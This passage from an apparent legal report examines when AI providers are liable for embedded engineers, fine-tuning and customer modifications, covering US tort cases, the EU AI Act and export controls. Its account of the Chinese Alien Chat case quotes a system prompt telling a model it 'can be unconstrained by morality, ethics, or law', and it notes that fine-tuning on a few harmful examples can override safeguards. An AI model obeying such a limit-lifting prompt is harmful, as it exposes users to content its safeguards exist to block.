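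Negligence fits the cases of the people officers held by mistake better than those of the government critics, because an engineer who misreads a phone record has been careless. An engineer who writes the rule about demonstrations has done exactly what the ministry wanted, so accomplice law fits that case more naturally.

### When the customer has borrowed the engineer

The provider would probably reply that the engineer was really working for the ministry. If an employer lends out a worker and gives up all control over the work, the borrower alone becomes liable for the worker's mistakes. Courts developed this borrowed-employee rule in cases about docks and building sites, where workers from several companies often work on the same job.

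In the 1909 case, a Standard Oil employee operated a winch that loaded cases of oil onto a ship. He couldn't see into the hold, so he waited for a whistle from one of the loading contractor's employees. He once lowered a load before the whistle and hit one of the contractor's workers. The Court held that the winch operator was still working for Standard Oil, because the whistle was cooperation and not control. It distinguished real direction from "mere suggestion as to details", and treated the power to dismiss a worker as useful but not decisive evidence.

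In *Marsh v. Tilley Steel Co* (1980), Tilley Steel lent a crane operator to another contractor for an afternoon. A concrete form slid off the load and badly injured one of the borrower's workers. The borrower had told the operator what to move, but the operator decided how to move it. The borrower could ask for a different operator but could not fire this one. The Supreme Court of California held that a jury could find Tilley Steel liable. It added that when two employers share control, the lender is liable for the full damages along with the borrower.

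The California court listed five signs that a worker is still the original employer's employee. We can apply them to an engineer who spends eight months at a bank whose project manager decides every morning what to build next.

| Sign that the provider is still the employer | The engineer at the bank |
|---|---|
| The customer does not pay the worker and cannot fire them | Present: the bank can ask for a replacement, but only the provider can fire the engineer |
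| The worker is skilled and controls the details | Present: the manager chooses the task, and the engineer decides how to do it |
| The work is not the customer's usual business | Unclear: the bank's business is lending, but it also employs programmers |
| The job is brief | Absent |
| The worker uses the original employer's tools | Partly present: the model is the provider's, the data and computers are the bank's |

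Daily direction from the bank would therefore probably not free the provider from liability. Insurance Journal's *Nonemployee ‘Employees’* (2015) adds that a customer without the skill to supervise a specialist has probably not borrowed one, since "one cannot control what one does not understand". Many customers pay for embedded engineers because they lack that skill. The provider would have a better argument if the bank had its own strong AI team that reviewed every code change.

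### Contractors inside the chain of command

The closest recent case is against the military contractor CACI, whose staff were much more deeply embedded than most engineers. In 2003 the company supplied civilian interrogators to the US Army at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. In 2024 a jury found it liable for conspiring in the abuse of three detainees and awarded them $42 million.

In *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, CACI argued that the Army had borrowed its interrogators. The contract documents and organisation charts placed them under military command, but the Fourth Circuit pointed to evidence that the Army did not supervise them adequately and that CACI's site manager, Dan Porvaznik, had considerable control. He checked interrogators' qualifications, observed many interrogations, and testified that he would have stopped any in which he saw physical abuse.

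During its deliberations, the jury asked, "Does control mean full control or some control?" The judge replied that the jurors had to decide whether the Army alone or both the Army and CACI had the power to control the interrogations. The jury rejected CACI's defence, and in March 2026 the appeals court held that the jury had enough evidence to do so. The court noted that the interrogators still had strong ties to CACI and had been at the prison for only a few months.

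But on 28 August the same court ordered the case dismissed, because the Supreme Court's decision in Cisco had removed the only kind of claim the detainees still had. The new opinion, the Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), does not discuss borrowed employees. The March opinion no longer binds anyone, though other judges may still find its reasoning persuasive.

An AI provider's project manager who reviews the engineers' work each week would look a lot like Porvaznik. A provider that wanted to reduce its liability by not supervising would also have to give up its right to supervise, which would leave it less able to prevent the harm.

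Deborah DeMott, who drafted the American Law Institute's current summary of agency law, filed *Brief of Amica Curiae Professor Deborah A. DeMott in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) in the case. She explains that courts presume a lent worker remains the lender's employee. She adds that if one employer is immune from suit, a court must still assess the other's liability. This matters for government customers, since a foreign ministry may well be immune in an American court.

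In version C, the engineers have worked in the ministry's offices for over a year, and the ministry could argue that a long assignment can weaken the original employer's control. But the provider chose the engineers and could recall them, and the engineers can stop the system. The summary that DeMott drafted favours placing liability on the employer better able to prevent the injury. The provider would probably remain liable for the engineers' negligence, perhaps together with the ministry.

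A provider working for the US military might instead argue that it was doing the government's work. The Supreme Court limited this defence in a 2026 case about a bombing on an American base. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, and an injured soldier alleged that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber as Army policy required. The lower courts rejected the soldier's claim, as the law firm Bracewell (2026) describes, but the Supreme Court refused to protect a contractor for conduct the government never authorised.

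### Taking on a duty to protect others

A company that agrees to make something safer can owe a duty of care to people it has no contract with. The rule appears in section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an older work in the same series as the component-parts rule, and many state courts follow it. It applies when someone undertakes a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect third parties, performs it carelessly, and physical harm results. At least one of three further conditions must also hold:

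- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The company had taken on a duty that its customer owed to the injured person.
- The harm occurred because the customer or the injured person relied on the service.

A California appeals court applied the rule to a safety consultant. A dairy paid the consultant $24,000 a year, under a handshake agreement, to help with safety training, inspections and similar work. In September 2012 a tractor with a front-end loader killed a 19-year-old worker who was sweeping. His parents alleged that the consultant had failed to plan for people working on foot near heavy machinery. The trial judge dismissed their claim, but the appeals court revived it. A consultant may be liable even without fully taking over the employer's safety duties, according to a summary by the law firm Severson.

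An embedded engineer who agrees to build safety tests could be in a similar position. Suppose an engineer embedded with the maker of the delivery robots agrees to test whether they stop for pedestrians but forgets to test them in rain, and on a wet day a robot breaks someone's hip.

The engineer's tests probably did not increase the risk by themselves, since incomplete tests are usually better than none, but they might have if the company cancelled a more thorough test because of them. The second condition is easier to meet, because the company owes pedestrians reasonable care and gave the engineer part of that job. The third would be met if the company launched the robots because they had passed the engineer's tests. Any one of the conditions is enough, so the pedestrian would have a good argument that the engineer, and therefore the provider, owed them a duty of care.

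The strength of the claim depends heavily on the terms of the job. If the engineer had agreed in writing to test only in dry weather, and the company had planned to do the rain testing itself, the claim would be much weaker. Because the parties made their deal with a handshake at the dairy, they were left arguing about what the consultant had agreed to do.

Courts don't treat every technical service as a promise to protect the public. In *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc* (Pennsylvania Superior Court, 2011), an engineering firm had measured a beryllium plant's emissions and found that they exceeded federal limits. It told the plant's owners but not the authorities or the people living nearby. Neighbours sued, and a trial judge ruled for the firm. An engineer who measures a model's accuracy for the customer may likewise owe less to outsiders than one who agrees to make the system safe for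 them.

A provider that builds a dangerous system without testing it can still be liable for building it carelessly, so refusing to do safety work is not a safe way to avoid liability under this rule.

The rule helps the ministry's detainees only if the engineers in version C took on some protective task. If the engineers promised to catch mistaken matches (such as shared surnames and misdialled calls) before officers received the list, people detained because of those mistakes could argue that the officers relied on the check. It would be harder to argue that the engineers took over a duty the ministry owed each resident, because courts often find that public agencies owe their duties to the public as a whole. In *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, the Kansas Court of Appeals took that view of a state agency's duty to investigate reports of child abuse, although it accepted that an agency can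 take on a duty to an individual through its own actions.

The larger obstacle is that section 324A covers only physical harm. A detainee injured by guards might qualify, but one who only lost three weeks of freedom might not. The government critics would gain little from the promise, since the engineers never agreed to protect them from the ministry's policy.

### Mobley v. Workday

A provider can also become liable because its customer has delegated a decision to it. This can happen without embedded engineers, as a lawsuit against the software company Workday shows.

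Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with a disability. He applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. American employment discrimination laws cover employers and their agents, and Mobley argued that Workday was acting as the employers' agent.

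In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed that argument to go ahead. She wrote that Workday's software was not merely applying employers' criteria "in a rote way" but was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). By contrast, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be an agent if an employer used it to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over forty, because the program would only be carrying out the employer's decision.

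Lin dismissed a separate claim that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination under California law, Labor and Employment Law Insights reports. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. A provider can therefore face such a claim even if it didn't know that its software disadvantaged anyone. That lack of knowledge would usually defeat a claim that the provider was an accomplice.

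Chang thinks the hardest cases arise when software only recommends candidates and a recruiter makes the final choice. He argues that if recruiters almost never reject a recommendation, the software is effectively deciding. He would not extend the theory to a developer that publishes a model's weights for employers to run themselves, because the employers have not delegated anything to the developer. Regulations California adopted in 2025 define an employer's agent in terms similar to Lin's and expressly cover decisions made by automated systems.

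Workday still disputes its role. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that customers choose and configure the features and that there is no evidence its AI scored those applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, which Lin has allowed to proceed as a group action for now. In June she refused to dismiss most of the latest claims, but she has not decided whether Workday is liable, as the lawyer Sunshine Fellows stresses in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (2026). A hearing on the proposed class action is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

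If Lin's approach survives, a provider's liability will depend more on how much of the decision its system makes than on how much help it gave the customer. A provider could become an agent by selling a standard product that automatically rejects applicants, but might not become one by having an engineer spend a year building a searchable archive of CVs. Embedded engineers would still add to the risk if they chose the cutoff score for rejecting applicants, because the provider's staff would then be setting the hiring criteria.

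In version C, the ranking seems to heavily influence the decision, since officers detain people straight from the list. But Mobley depends on employment laws that cover agents, and those laws don't apply to detentions. Under general legal principles, an agent is liable for its own wrongs, even when it follows instructions, but not for wrongs that only its principal committed. The provider therefore could not defend an engineer's careless code by saying the ministry had approved it. However, being the ministry's agent would not by itself make the provider liable for what the officers did.

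### What the contract can change

A contract for embedded engineers usually divides the cost of mistakes between the provider and the customer. A warranty is a promise that the work will meet some standard, such as reasonable professional skill. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid. An indemnity requires one party to cover certain losses the other suffers. An acceptance clause defines when the customer is considered to have approved the finished work.

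These terms generally cannot take away the claim of an injured person who never agreed to them. Suppose the robot maker paid the provider $2 million for its engineers, and the contract caps the provider's liability at that amount. A pedestrian wins $5 million against both companies, in a state where either can be made to pay the full sum. If the robot maker pays, the cap limits its recovery from the provider to $2 million. If the pedestrian collects from the provider, the provider has to pay the whole $5 million despite the cap. It could then recover money from the robot maker if the robot maker had agreed to indemnify it.

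Acceptance works similarly. The robot maker may lose its right to complain about a fault after it has approved the work, but its approval does not bind the pedestrian. The provider can still use the acceptance tests as evidence that it was careful, or that the robot maker knew about a weakness and launched anyway.

According to Chang, Workday already negotiates indemnities with its customers. He considers this the normal way for companies to share this kind of risk, and a reason to doubt that agency liability would cripple the software industry. He is probably right when the customer is solvent, but an indemnity doesn't protect the provider from losses it can't recover from the customer.

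A government may refuse to pay and be hard to sue. CACI tried to make the United States cover any judgment over Abu Ghraib, but in March 2026 the Fourth Circuit held that the government was immune. (The question became moot when CACI won in August.) The provider in version C could face the same problem if the ministry promised to cover all claims and then invoked immunity.

The contract can also help an outsider prove a claim. The detainees in the CACI case used CACI's contract and code of conduct to show that the company had accepted responsibility for supervising its staff. If a provider assures the ministry that it will closely supervise its engineers, it will find it harder to argue later that the ministry had borrowed them.

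### What courts have not decided about AI engineers

No American court appears to have decided a claim against an AI provider over the work of an embedded engineer, so the older cases have to serve as a guide. Those cases involved broken legs, a death and torture, while AI systems often harm people by ranking them badly. The most important open question for version C may be whether an engineer owes a duty of care to someone who loses their freedom or a job because of a carelessly produced score.

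Courts have also not settled what counts as reasonable care in this work. A judge can ask other crane operators how a competent one would have moved the load, but it is less clear how many cases a competent AI engineer would check before letting police use a ranking. The answer may change as testing methods improve.

It could be hard even to tell whose mistake it was. If an engineer asked a coding agent to write the scoring method and didn't check the result, the provider could not avoid liability just because software wrote the faulty line, since the engineer may have been careless in trusting it. If the engineer checked it carefully and still missed the fault, there may be no negligent employee for whom the provider is liable. The detainee might then have to argue that the provider should not have used the agent for this work at all.

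Some customers, perhaps including Ode's, will have engineers from two companies. The cases on shared control suggest that both employers can be liable for the same engineer, but each could claim that the other was supervising. After an engineer leaves, tests that were adequate when written may miss new faults if the customer changes its data. A court would then have to decide whether the provider had promised to build the tests or to keep the system safe.

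## Who becomes the regulated provider when a model is modified

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to document, test and monitor an AI model or system according to legal roles, such as "provider". It sets these duties in advance, whereas courts usually decide who was responsible after someone has been hurt. An AI company that sells a model to a bank can be the provider of the model, while the bank is the provider of the system it builds with that model. A customer that changes what it bought can take over a role the AI company previously held.

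### Models, systems and deployers

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is a trained model that can do many different tasks, and a system is a working product built around a model. Three roles matter most here:

- **Model provider:** develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.
- **System provider:** does the same with a system, or puts a system into service for its own use.
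- **Deployer:** uses a system professionally.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model provider must document the model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

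Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

System providers have their heaviest duties when a system is "high-risk", a category that covers many uses in hiring, education, policing and border control. These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products.

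A system already in service on those dates comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though Mayer Brown finds it unclear how this applies to public authorities. An embedded engineer who redesigns a bank's old credit-scoring system in 2028 could therefore bring it under the Act.

### How a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 lists three ways in which a customer or another outsider becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

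- **Rebranding.** A staffing agency puts its own name on another company's tool for ranking job applicants. The two companies can still agree to divide the duties differently.
- **Substantial modification.** A bank changes a high-risk system in a way the original provider did not plan for when it checked the system against the Act. The change must also affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements, or alter its purpose.
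- **Change of purpose.** A company takes a system that was not high-risk and puts it to a high-risk use. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of using a chatbot for recruitment or credit scoring.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it still has to help the new provider. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

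The Commission's May 2026 draft guidance makes such a statement even more valuable. According to Mayer Brown, a company that presents its system as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, will be treated as having intended them, which would make the system high-risk from the start. An AI company that sells a general chatbot therefore has a strong incentive to exclude those uses in writing, even if it suspects some customers will ignore the exclusion. The exclusion would be hard to take seriously in version C of the running example, where the company's own engineers build the police ranking.

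A company that supplies a model, tool or service for someone else's high-risk system must also agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give the system's provider. This could cover an API supplier or a company that sends engineers. But the agreement is between the two businesses, so a detainee would not be a party to it.

Article 25 leaves unclear who becomes the provider when an outside engineer modifies a system. Suppose an AI company's engineers substantially modify a credit-scoring system that a bank bought from another supplier. The article covers modifications by a "third-party", so the engineers' employer might become the provider, but the bank could equally be treated as having made the modification because it hired them. In June 2026 the AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on how companies share responsibility,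 according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### Who provides the ministry's system

The ministry in the running example is outside the EU, so the Act would mostly not apply to it. If the ministry belonged to a member state, the ranking would probably be high-risk, unless it fell under the Act's ban on certain kinds of crime prediction or its exemption for national security. The Act makes an exception for AI that only prepares material for a human decision, but under the draft guidance a specific recommendation or evaluation does not qualify, and a score from 0 to 100 is an evaluation.

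In version A the ministry would be both the provider and the deployer of the ranking system, because it built the system and uses it. The AI company would only be the provider of the underlying model.

In version C, the ministry would probably be the provider even if its staff wrote none of the code, because it ordered the ranking and puts it into service under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company as the provider of a model if it has another company develop the model and then puts it on the market. The Act defines the provider of a system in much the same way. The AI company would find it much harder to avoid that role if it supplied the ranking under its own brand.

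So an AI company may take on fewer duties under the Act by spending a year on engineering work than by putting its name on the finished system. In a negligence case, a court would instead look at who did the work and how carefully they did it.

### The one-third rule

Fine-tuning raises a separate question because it changes the model, not just the system around it. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't specify who is responsible for that model.

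The Commission's guidelines address this gap by treating a company that modifies someone else's model as a model provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

For a large language model, the guidelines estimate the number of training operations with a simple formula:

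operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are mainly the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token and another four to work out how to adjust the weights.

Suppose the ministry's training file in version B contains 40,000 old cases of 2,500 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in all. One pass through the file on a model with 200 billion parameters takes about:

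6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is one third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The ministry's training used about 1/28,000 of that amount. The ministry would need more than a billion case files to reach the threshold in a single pass.

Because fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters roughly the same, a customer in effect meets the rule's test only if it trains the model on more than a third as much text as the developer did. Hardly any customer has that much text. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test, and says it is meant mainly for the future, when companies may spend far more on modifying models.

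Customers often don't know how much computing the original training took. If they can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A customer that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the customer must also take on the additional duties for such models.

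The guidelines do not bind courts, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission's page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025. The rule appears to be unchanged, since the Commission's FAQ still gives the one-third figure.

A rule based on computing power is easy to check, and it spares thousands of small businesses from documenting every adjustment. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, since fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can override many of a model's safeguards. The ministry could also teach a model to single out demonstrators while staying far below the threshold.

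### Whose modification it is

The one-third rule applies only to a "downstream" modifier, which the Commission describes as separate from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. When the original provider develops its model further, or has someone else do so for it, the Commission considers the result the same model. The provider's duties continue, and no threshold applies.

This distinction matters a great deal in version B, where the AI company's specialists do the training, so the fine-tuned model probably counts as a continuation of the company's own. The company would have to keep the documentation up to date and, if the model posed systemic risk, consider how the training had changed that risk. The company could argue that its specialists were working for the ministry, which supplied the data and set the goal. Under the guidelines, such questions are decided case by case,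 but control over the weights may be an important factor, and the AI company has that control until the handover.

Self-serve fine-tuning is harder to classify, because the customer starts the training but the AI company keeps the weights. The Commission mentions fine-tuning through an API as an example of why control over the weights matters, which suggests the AI company may be responsible for changes none of its employees has looked at. If the customer downloads the weights and does the training itself, the modification is clearly the customer's. But it will almost always fall below the threshold, so nobody takes on a model provider's duties for the change.

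| | Model provider under the AI Act | Provider of the ranking system under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A: API access | The AI company | The ministry, which built the system |
| B: Supported fine-tuning | The AI company, probably for the fine-tuned model too | Probably the ministry, which puts the model to use |
| C: Embedded engineers | The AI company | Probably the ministry, unless the system carries the AI company's name |

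If staff of Ode, Anthropic's joint venture, fine-tuned a model, a regulator would also have to decide whether they were acting on Anthropic's behalf.

### Proposals for a better test

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep a computing threshold but add "consequence scanning", which means checking whether a modification creates a new risk or makes an existing one worse. One of their examples is a chatbot that decides who is eligible for car insurance. If an insurer fine-tunes it on biased past decisions, the chatbot may discriminate against the same customers. The training might take very little computing, so a test based on computing alone would miss the problem.

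They also propose "federated compliance", in which the model's developer would test the original with standard benchmarks and the company that customized it would test the new version in the setting where people will use it. If the developer keeps a copy of the original, investigators can run both versions on the same input. If only the customized version misbehaves, the customization is the likely cause. A public database would record models and their modifications. Duties would grow with the extent of the modification and with the likelihood and severity of harm.

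This is a more sensible basis for regulation than computing power, but it depends heavily on who does the scanning. The ministry wants demonstrators detained, so it would not regard their detention as a failure. Comparing the two versions also helps less when the AI company's own specialists did the fine-tuning, because the company's work may have caused the fault either way. The comparison could still show whether the fault came from the original training or the fine-tuning.

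Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider whether regulators should focus on the companies that modify models or on those that develop them. They use a broad definition of modification, which includes building software around a model to extend what it can do. They set out three options:

| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the modifiers | Make them test for new dangerous capabilities | They are numerous and varied, and may not know enough about the original model |
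| Regulate the original developers | Make them restrict risky modifications | They can't foresee every modification, and may restrict harmless ones too |
| Rely on existing liability law and voluntary guidance | Publish good practice for both | It may not reduce the risk enough |

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and covering the risks of modification in any rules for the original developers. They would regulate modifiers directly only where modifiers could still raise the risk unacceptably. This order makes sense for dangers such as help with biological weapons, since a few developers can build in safeguards and refuse some training jobs. It works less well for the ministry's ranking, where the danger comes from the customer's purpose, and a developer that has never spoken to the customer may not recognise it.

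Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, objects to treating fine-tuning as ordinary use. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes what a model will do and how risky it is, and argues that liability should therefore follow the ability to control those changes. A company that fine-tunes a model would owe a duty of care throughout the process, be separately responsible for its data, and have to disclose risks and keep records. Foreseeability would be judged objectively, so the company could not escape liability just because it failed to foresee that the model might gain a new ability.

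Zhang's approach would place more responsibility on the specialists' employer in version B than the accomplice rules do, because a detainee would not have to prove what the specialists actually knew. Zhang thinks the AI Act's rules on substantial modification already point in this direction, while China's rules on generative AI lack a specific way of assigning responsibility for fine-tuning. But a customer can sometimes get the same result as fine-tuning with a few sentences of instructions.

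### Companion chatbots in California and China

A law can avoid having to measure modifications by regulating whoever offers the finished service. California's SB 243 does this for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. According to the legal technology company HaystackID, the law requires operators to disclose information, adopt safety protocols and report to the authorities. An operator is the company that makes the chatbot available to users, so it has the same duties whether it trained the model, fine-tuned it or wrote instructions for another company's model.

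This is much simpler than the AI Act's approach, but it works best for a narrow type of product with an obvious operator. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that senators introduced in September 2025, addresses modification more directly. It would make developers liable for defective AI systems and extend liability to businesses that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system.

Chinese courts have sent people to prison for modifying a companion chatbot using only instructions. The app, Alien Chat, let users talk to AI characters. Its developers connected it to a language model from outside China and launched it in June 2023. They wrote and revised the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives with each user's messages. According to HaystackID, the prompts allowed explicit sexual content and told the model it "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or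 law".

The app attracted 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (roughly $520,000). Police arrested two developers in April 2024. Investigators sampled 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 as obscene, according to 扬子晚报's (Yangtse Evening Post) *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). The obscene segments came from 141 of the 150 users.

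In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The prompts were a main reason the court treated them as producers. The defence argued that the prompts were meant to make conversations livelier, and that the foreign model tended to produce explicit answers anyway. It asked for experiments to test whether the same prompts necessarily led to obscene output.

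The appeal court upheld both sentences on 3 December 2026 but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material, as Liu (刘) reports in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (2026). Police had referred the case to prosecutors as production, among other offences, but prosecutors charged dissemination. Early press reports did not explain the court's reasons, so it is unclear how much weight the court gave to the prompts.

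The judge did explain the reasoning in a similar case, in which a court in Yuyao, in eastern China, convicted six people who had used rewritten prompts, preset characters and an image generator to sell obscene chats and pictures. According to 法治日报's (Legal Daily) *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), the judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said the defendants had turned a general tool into one dedicated to crime. Users chose the characters and typed the requests, but only within a framework the defendants had built, so the court found that the defendants had substantial control over the output. Their sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and they did not appeal.

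Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University quoted by HaystackID, questions whether developers should be punished for helping users who are not punished themselves. The Yuyao court reasoned that the developers had produced the material themselves. Chinese rules on generative AI also give service providers the legal responsibilities of content producers, which makes that conclusion easier to reach than in many other countries.

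In both cases the courts punished people who had adapted a model, not the company that first trained it. Writing a prompt involves no training, so it could never meet the Commission's one-third test, however drastically it changes a model's behaviour. It could still make someone the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 if it changed the system's purpose.

The reasoning in the Yuyao case would count against the ministry in version A, because the ministry wrote its own instruction about demonstrators. In version C it would count against the AI company's engineer, who wrote the same rule into the scoring method. But the Chinese courts applied a law that made the output itself illegal, whereas a score next to a resident's name is harmless until an officer acts on it.

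## How export controls treat know-how and technical assistance

Export law can forbid a provider from helping a customer before the customer has hurt anyone. Governments require a licence for certain goods and kinds of help, and a company that provides them without one breaks the law even if its customer harms no one. The ministry's detainees could not sue under these rules, but the rules might have stopped the provider from taking the job.

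One reason to regulate technical assistance is that it can replace goods. A country that can't buy a machine may be able to build one if an experienced engineer explains how. Assistance can also help a customer do more with the goods it already has. If an expert's advice cuts the computing a training run needs by a third, 2,000 chips can do work that would otherwise take 3,000.

In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the president to control exports, as well as what Americans do in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of most civilian technology, amended its rules in 2021 to carry this out.

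### Secret and published information

BIS's Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, make, use or repair a product. An engineer can pass on technology in a drawing or a conversation. This usually requires a licence only if the technology is on BIS's control list, and most entries cover only the information "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that makes a product sensitive. An engineer can therefore explain how a jet engine works without a licence, but may need one to explain the process that lets a particular turbine blade survive extreme heat.

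The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* also treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, briefings and site visits among the ways this can happen. A provider in California could export controlled technology to China by explaining it to a visiting Chinese customer, or to one of its own Chinese engineers on a work visa.

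Published information, the results of fundamental research, the contents of patents and what universities teach in their listed courses are all exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The exemption for published information depends on whether the information is public, not on how general it is. A training method devised for one customer's problem is exempt if the provider posts it online for everyone, but a method the provider keeps secret is not, even if it would suit many customers.

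Technology that normally needs no licence may need one if the exporter knows the customer plans to use it for certain weapons or for military intelligence in certain countries.

### Help that needs no product

Section 744.6 of the same regulations restricts what "US persons" do, wherever they work. The term includes American companies, citizens and permanent residents. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (eCFR, the government's online text, as of August 2026) requires them to get a licence before they "support" certain nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities abroad. The same applies to supporting military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few countries under even stricter US restrictions, such as Iran.

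Support includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of these users. Help can count even if it is neither tailored nor secret, so installing standard accounting software for a Chinese military intelligence unit could qualify. The section exempts published information from its rules on chip-making, but not from its rules on weapons and military intelligence. When someone applies for a licence to support military intelligence, BIS presumes it will refuse.

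"Knowledge" is broader here than in everyday speech because it includes being aware that something is highly probable. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* predicts that BIS will rely more on this part of the definition. Avoiding learning about a customer protects a company no more than it would in accomplice law, where wilful blindness can count as knowledge.

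The chip-making rules come closest to regulating embedded engineers. They require a licence to install, maintain or repair certain equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, even if the equipment isn't American. They exempt individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, but not those employed by Chinese chipmakers. After the first version took effect in October 2022, American engineers began leaving Chinese chip companies. As of August 2026, that section of the export regulations had no similar rule for engineers who help Chinese companies train AI models.

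BIS has considered much broader controls. Congress has authorised it to control Americans' activities relating to foreign "military, security, or intelligence services". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed covering ordinary military users, military production and civilian intelligence agencies. A companion proposal covered police and other security services in countries under a US arms embargo. Two years later, section 744.6 included neither proposal. If it had, the ministry's provider might have needed a licence in some countries simply because of whom it was helping.

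### Weapons, reactors and the European rules

The State Department's arms regulations are stricter about technical assistance. A company needs approval to provide a "defense service", which includes helping foreigners design, modify, repair or use a weapon or another item on the US Munitions List, and training foreign forces. Information commonly taught in schools is not controlled "technical data", but a service can still need approval even if the engineer relies entirely on public information. For example, an engineer who fitted an ordinary vision model to a foreign missile would probably need approval, even if the customer had promised not to use the missile.

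A supplier can get into legal trouble for advice alone. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite that the American company Loral had built for a customer. Loral's engineers took part in a review of the failure, as suppliers normally do, and the findings reached China without State Department approval. The US government alleged that this could help China improve its missiles, and Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002.

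Nuclear help has its own rules, in Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations. They define technical assistance to include instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting. Public information and the results of fundamental research are exempt. Help with reactors or nuclear fuel can need specific permission even for a civilian power plant, though a peaceful purpose helps a company get it. Whether specific permission is needed depends on the country and the activity, and the rules are strictest for enrichment and reprocessing. In 2017 a court sentenced Szuhsiung Ho, an American engineer, to two years in prison after he recruited experts to help a Chinese state nuclear company without permission.

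The European Union's rules depend more on what the helper knows or what the authorities have told it. Article 8 of Regulation 2021/821 covers technical assistance related to items on the EU's dual-use control list, which have both civilian and military uses. The helper needs permission if a national authority tells it that the items may be intended for certain purposes, including weapons of mass destruction and military use in a country under an arms embargo. If the helper discovers this itself, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require permission. Public information and basic research are again exempt, as is the minimum help needed to install or repair an item that already has an export licence.

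Article 5 of the regulation lets authorities require a licence to export unlisted surveillance products that may be used for internal repression, but Article 8 does not extend this to technical assistance. A European company might therefore need permission to send the ministry surveillance software, but not to send an engineer who only gives advice about it.

### Training a listed terrorist group

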